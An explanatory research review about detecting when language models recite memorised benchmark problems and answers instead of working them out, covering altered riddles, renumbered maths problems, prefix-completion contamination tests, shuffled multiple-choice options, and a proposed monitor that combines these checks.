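| Model | Riddles completed | Originals solved | Altered versions solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
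| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in how closely the model's completion matched the riddle's text multiplied the odds of success by 1.43 for the original and by 0.76 for the altered version. A 50% chance of success would become 59% for the original and 43% for the altered version. This is good evidence that recitation caused some of the errors, because general ability should help with both versions.

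Recitation probably didn't cause all of these errors. Some altered riddles still sound as if they have a trick, such as "Has keys and can open locks. What am I?", where the expected answer is a locksmith. A model may produce a new trick answer to such a riddle without recalling anything. Gemini 3.1 Pro also shows that a model can recall many riddles and still detect when they have changed.

The 100 people who took the same test did the opposite, solving 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions. Fascendini and colleagues conclude that people choose their strategies more flexibly. But the researchers excluded answers to riddles that participants already knew, which left little to recite. The Moses illusion suggests that people who knew the originals well would have made more mistakes on the altered versions.

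Recitation matters more in practical work. *MedEinst* (2026) altered medical cases so that the familiar diagnosis was wrong, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still gave that diagnosis 60.9% of the time. In *BrainBench* (2026), models averaged 40% on questions with an unstated physical constraint. For example, walking is usually good advice for a short trip, but a trip to a car wash requires bringing the car.

A model can take a familiar solution from its prompt as well as from its weights. *AlgoBench* (2026) changed programming problems so that the original algorithm no longer worked, and five models' success rates fell by an average of 16.0%. When Gemini 2.5 Flash also received the most similar original problem in its prompt, its rate of falling back on the old algorithm rose from 3.6% to 30.0%. A monitor that finds an outdated solution therefore has to check the prompt and any search results before attributing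 it to memory.

### Changing only names and numbers

Researchers can also change the details of a problem but keep the method of solving it the same. A model that has memorized the original answer will then get the new version wrong, while a model that works the answer out should do about equally well on both versions.

Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues created GSM-Symbolic to detect recited answers. They found that 25 models did worse on its new versions of 100 school math problems than on the originals, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

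Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant difference in only eight. One reason is the small sample of 100 original problems. If a model solves 80 of them, its score has a standard error of about four percentage points, so chance could explain a drop of that size. Testing 20 models separately at the usual 5% level would also produce about one significant result even if no model had a real difference.

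The new versions also contain larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. To separate harder arithmetic from the loss of a memorized problem, Długosz and colleagues measured the size of the numbers in each question as

γ = Σ log₁₀ *n*

where *n* stands for each whole number written in digits. A question that contains 7 and 8 has a γ of about 1.75, and one that contains 47 and 86 has a γ of about 3.61. They then estimated the chance *P* of a correct answer from

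ln[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = *u* + β₁*V* + β₂γ

Here *u* is the baseline for each original problem and its 50 new versions, which accounts for some problems being harder than others. *V* is 0 for the original and 1 for a new version. If β₁ is still clearly negative when the equation includes γ, larger numbers don't fully explain the drop. For four of the eight models, the difference between original and new versions was no longer significant once γ was included.

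Długosz and colleagues also changed the worked examples before each question. For phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the difference persisted when the examples used ordinary language but disappeared when the model wrote Python code for a computer to run, so its problem was probably arithmetic. For two other models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the difference appeared only with the original examples, and larger numbers did not explain it. The researchers found no other explanation for these two than patterns learned in training, though they can't rule out that the models are very sensitive to format.

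So the claim that language models in general can't reason has lost much of its support, but some models probably did benefit from familiar problems. A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and the retest covered only older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. The larger numbers also made the arithmetic harder, which could explain part of Hong and colleagues' result with GSM-Symbolic.

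Even a perfectly matched set of new problems can fail to reveal recitation. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2026) compares models' accuracy on existing and newly written Chinese riddles that depend on similar-sounding words. It points out that the gap in accuracy is only a lower bound on memorization, because a model may have memorized the old riddles and also be able to solve new ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed almost no gap, which is evidence that it can solve such riddles, but it may still have recalled the answers to the ones it knew.

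### Completing half a question

A more direct way to look for memorized questions is to give a model the beginning of one and see whether it supplies the rest. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B the words "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". The model continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power?" and then correctly answered 7. The question comes from MATH-500, a widely used set of mathematics problems, and nobody could work out its ending from those few words.

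The table shows how often two other models exactly reproduced the rest of a problem after seeing the first 60%.

| Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.0% of those from the newer LiveMathBench. This is strong evidence that the training data included test questions, a problem known as contamination.

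Wu and colleagues used this result to explain why reinforcement learning improved Qwen's MATH-500 score even when the rewards were random, but did little for Llama or made it worse. They suspected that the training made it easier for Qwen to retrieve memorized answers. To test this, they generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in Qwen's training data. On these, correct rewards improved the model steadily, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly made it worse.

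The experiment fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the new problems differ from MATH-500 in kind as well as age. They are long numerical expressions, while many MATH-500 problems require the model to find a method. Random rewards might help with one kind and not the other. Some of the improvement on MATH-500 also came from Qwen adapting to the chat format, which had lowered its scores before training.

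A model that can complete a question has seen it, but may still work out the answer. Failing to complete it proves little, since the model could have seen a translation or remember the answer without the exact wording. Longer excerpts are also easier to complete because they leave less text to predict. Llama completed none of the AIME 2025 problems from the first 60%, but 10% from the first 80%. Fascendini and colleagues cut riddles off at 40% because many end with a stock phrase such as "How is that possible?", which a model can supply without knowing the riddle.

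### Moving the right option

In a multiple-choice test, a model might remember that the answer is A without remembering what A said. Radha and Goktas (2025), in *On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It*, try to measure this by moving the right option. They assume that a model answers a question from memory with probability *M*, by reasoning with probability *R* and by guessing with probability *G*, and that these add up to 1. With four options, its accuracy is

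*A*₁ = *M* + *R* + *G*/4 when the right option is in the remembered position

*A*₂ = *M*/4 + *R* + *G*/4 when it is anywhere else

Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives

*M* = (*A*₁ − *A*₂)/0.75

*R* = (*A*₂ − 0.25)/0.75

In Radha and Goktas's example, a model is right 80% of the time when the correct answer is in position A and 45% of the time otherwise. The equations attribute 47% of its answers to memory, 27% to reasoning and 27% to guessing.

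These figures depend on the strong assumptions that reasoning always produces the right answer and that guesses are spread evenly over the four options. The equations also assume that a model relying on a remembered position is right a quarter of the time after the answer has moved, but a model that remembers "A" would choose A and be wrong every time. Replacing *M*/4 with 0 in the second equation changes the shares in the example to 35% memory, 38% reasoning and 27% guessing, which makes reasoning the largest share instead of tied for the smallest.

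The method can detect a memorized letter, but it counts a general preference for one position as memory and a memorized answer as reasoning. A model that has learned nothing about the questions and always chooses A has an *A*₁ of 1 and an *A*₂ of 0, which gives 133% memory and −33% reasoning. A model that has memorized the wording of every right option will choose it wherever it appears, so the equations attribute all its answers to reasoning.

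Radha and Goktas tested GPT-4o-mini on 198 difficult science questions, without written reasoning. The model did have such a preference, averaging 43% accuracy when the right option was always A and 24% when it was always D. They report that their equations' predictions closely match the observed accuracies, but this match is guaranteed because they calculated the shares from those same accuracies. Testing the equations would require predicting accuracy on something new, such as reworded options.

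### Combining the tests for one answer

These tests all work better on sets of questions than on single answers, but a monitor could combine several of them. It could check whether the model is familiar with a question, whether the model's answers change correctly when the question changes, and whether the model can answer without written reasoning or tools.

Suppose a model writes a few lines of working for the original two-car problem and answers 2.3 hours. If the monitor has access to the model's hidden states, it can read a familiarity signal from them. Otherwise, it can give the model the first 40% of the problem and check whether the model completes the text.

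The monitor then gives the model a problem about cars that drive in opposite directions and lets it reason as usual. It also has the model immediately answer the original problem and renumbered versions of it. One version could use a distance of 400 km and speeds of 50 and 60 km/h, which gives 400/110, or about 3.6 hours. Changing only the speeds to 50 and 80 km/h would be useless, because their sum would still be 130 and the answer would stay the same.

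| Familiar | Original, immediate answer | Renumbered, immediate answer | Opposite directions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Right | Wrong | "2.3 hours" | Recited answer |
| Yes | Right | Right | "2.3 hours" | Familiar method applied without checking that it fits |
| Yes | Right | Wrong | "Never" | Unclear: memorized answer, or written calculation |
| Yes | Right | Right | "Never" | Unclear: memorized answer, or silent calculation |
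| No | Wrong | Wrong | "Never" | Written calculation |

Asking more questions of the same kind can't settle the unclear cases, because the immediate answers show only what the model could have recalled, not whether it did so when it wrote its working. A Miracle Step in that working, where the right answer appears without support, would make it more likely that the model recited the answer.

Repeated attempts can make the comparison more precise. Suppose the model immediately solves the original problem 90% of the time and equally hard renumbered versions 30% of the time. Then at least (0.90 − 0.30)/0.90, or 67%, of its immediate successes on the original depend on something specific to that problem, most likely memory. As models get better at silent calculation, they will solve more of the renumbered versions immediately, and this difference will shrink even if they still recall the original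 answer.

Researchers have tested only parts of such a monitor on deployed models. Fascendini and colleagues came closest by comparing text completion with altered questions in nine models, including commercial ones. They found that the two were related across many riddles, but did not test whether this relationship could identify individual recited answers. Research on internal familiarity signals has mostly used names and facts, not memorized problems. A developer would also have to recheck any internal signal after further training, since Nabi found that the direction separating mathematical from factual questions had moved in a retrained model. No published test appears to combine all three checks on single answers from a deployed model.

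Such a test would need answers known to be either recited or worked out. These could come from two copies of a model, only one of which had memorized the problems. The monitor should flag many more answers from the copy that had memorized them.

The monitor's false alarm rate would matter as much as the share of recited answers it caught. If 5% of answers are recited, and the monitor catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest, only about 30% of the answers it flags will be recited. Each check also takes dozens of extra requests to the model, so monitoring would be practical only for a sample of answers or for those where a mistake would be serious.
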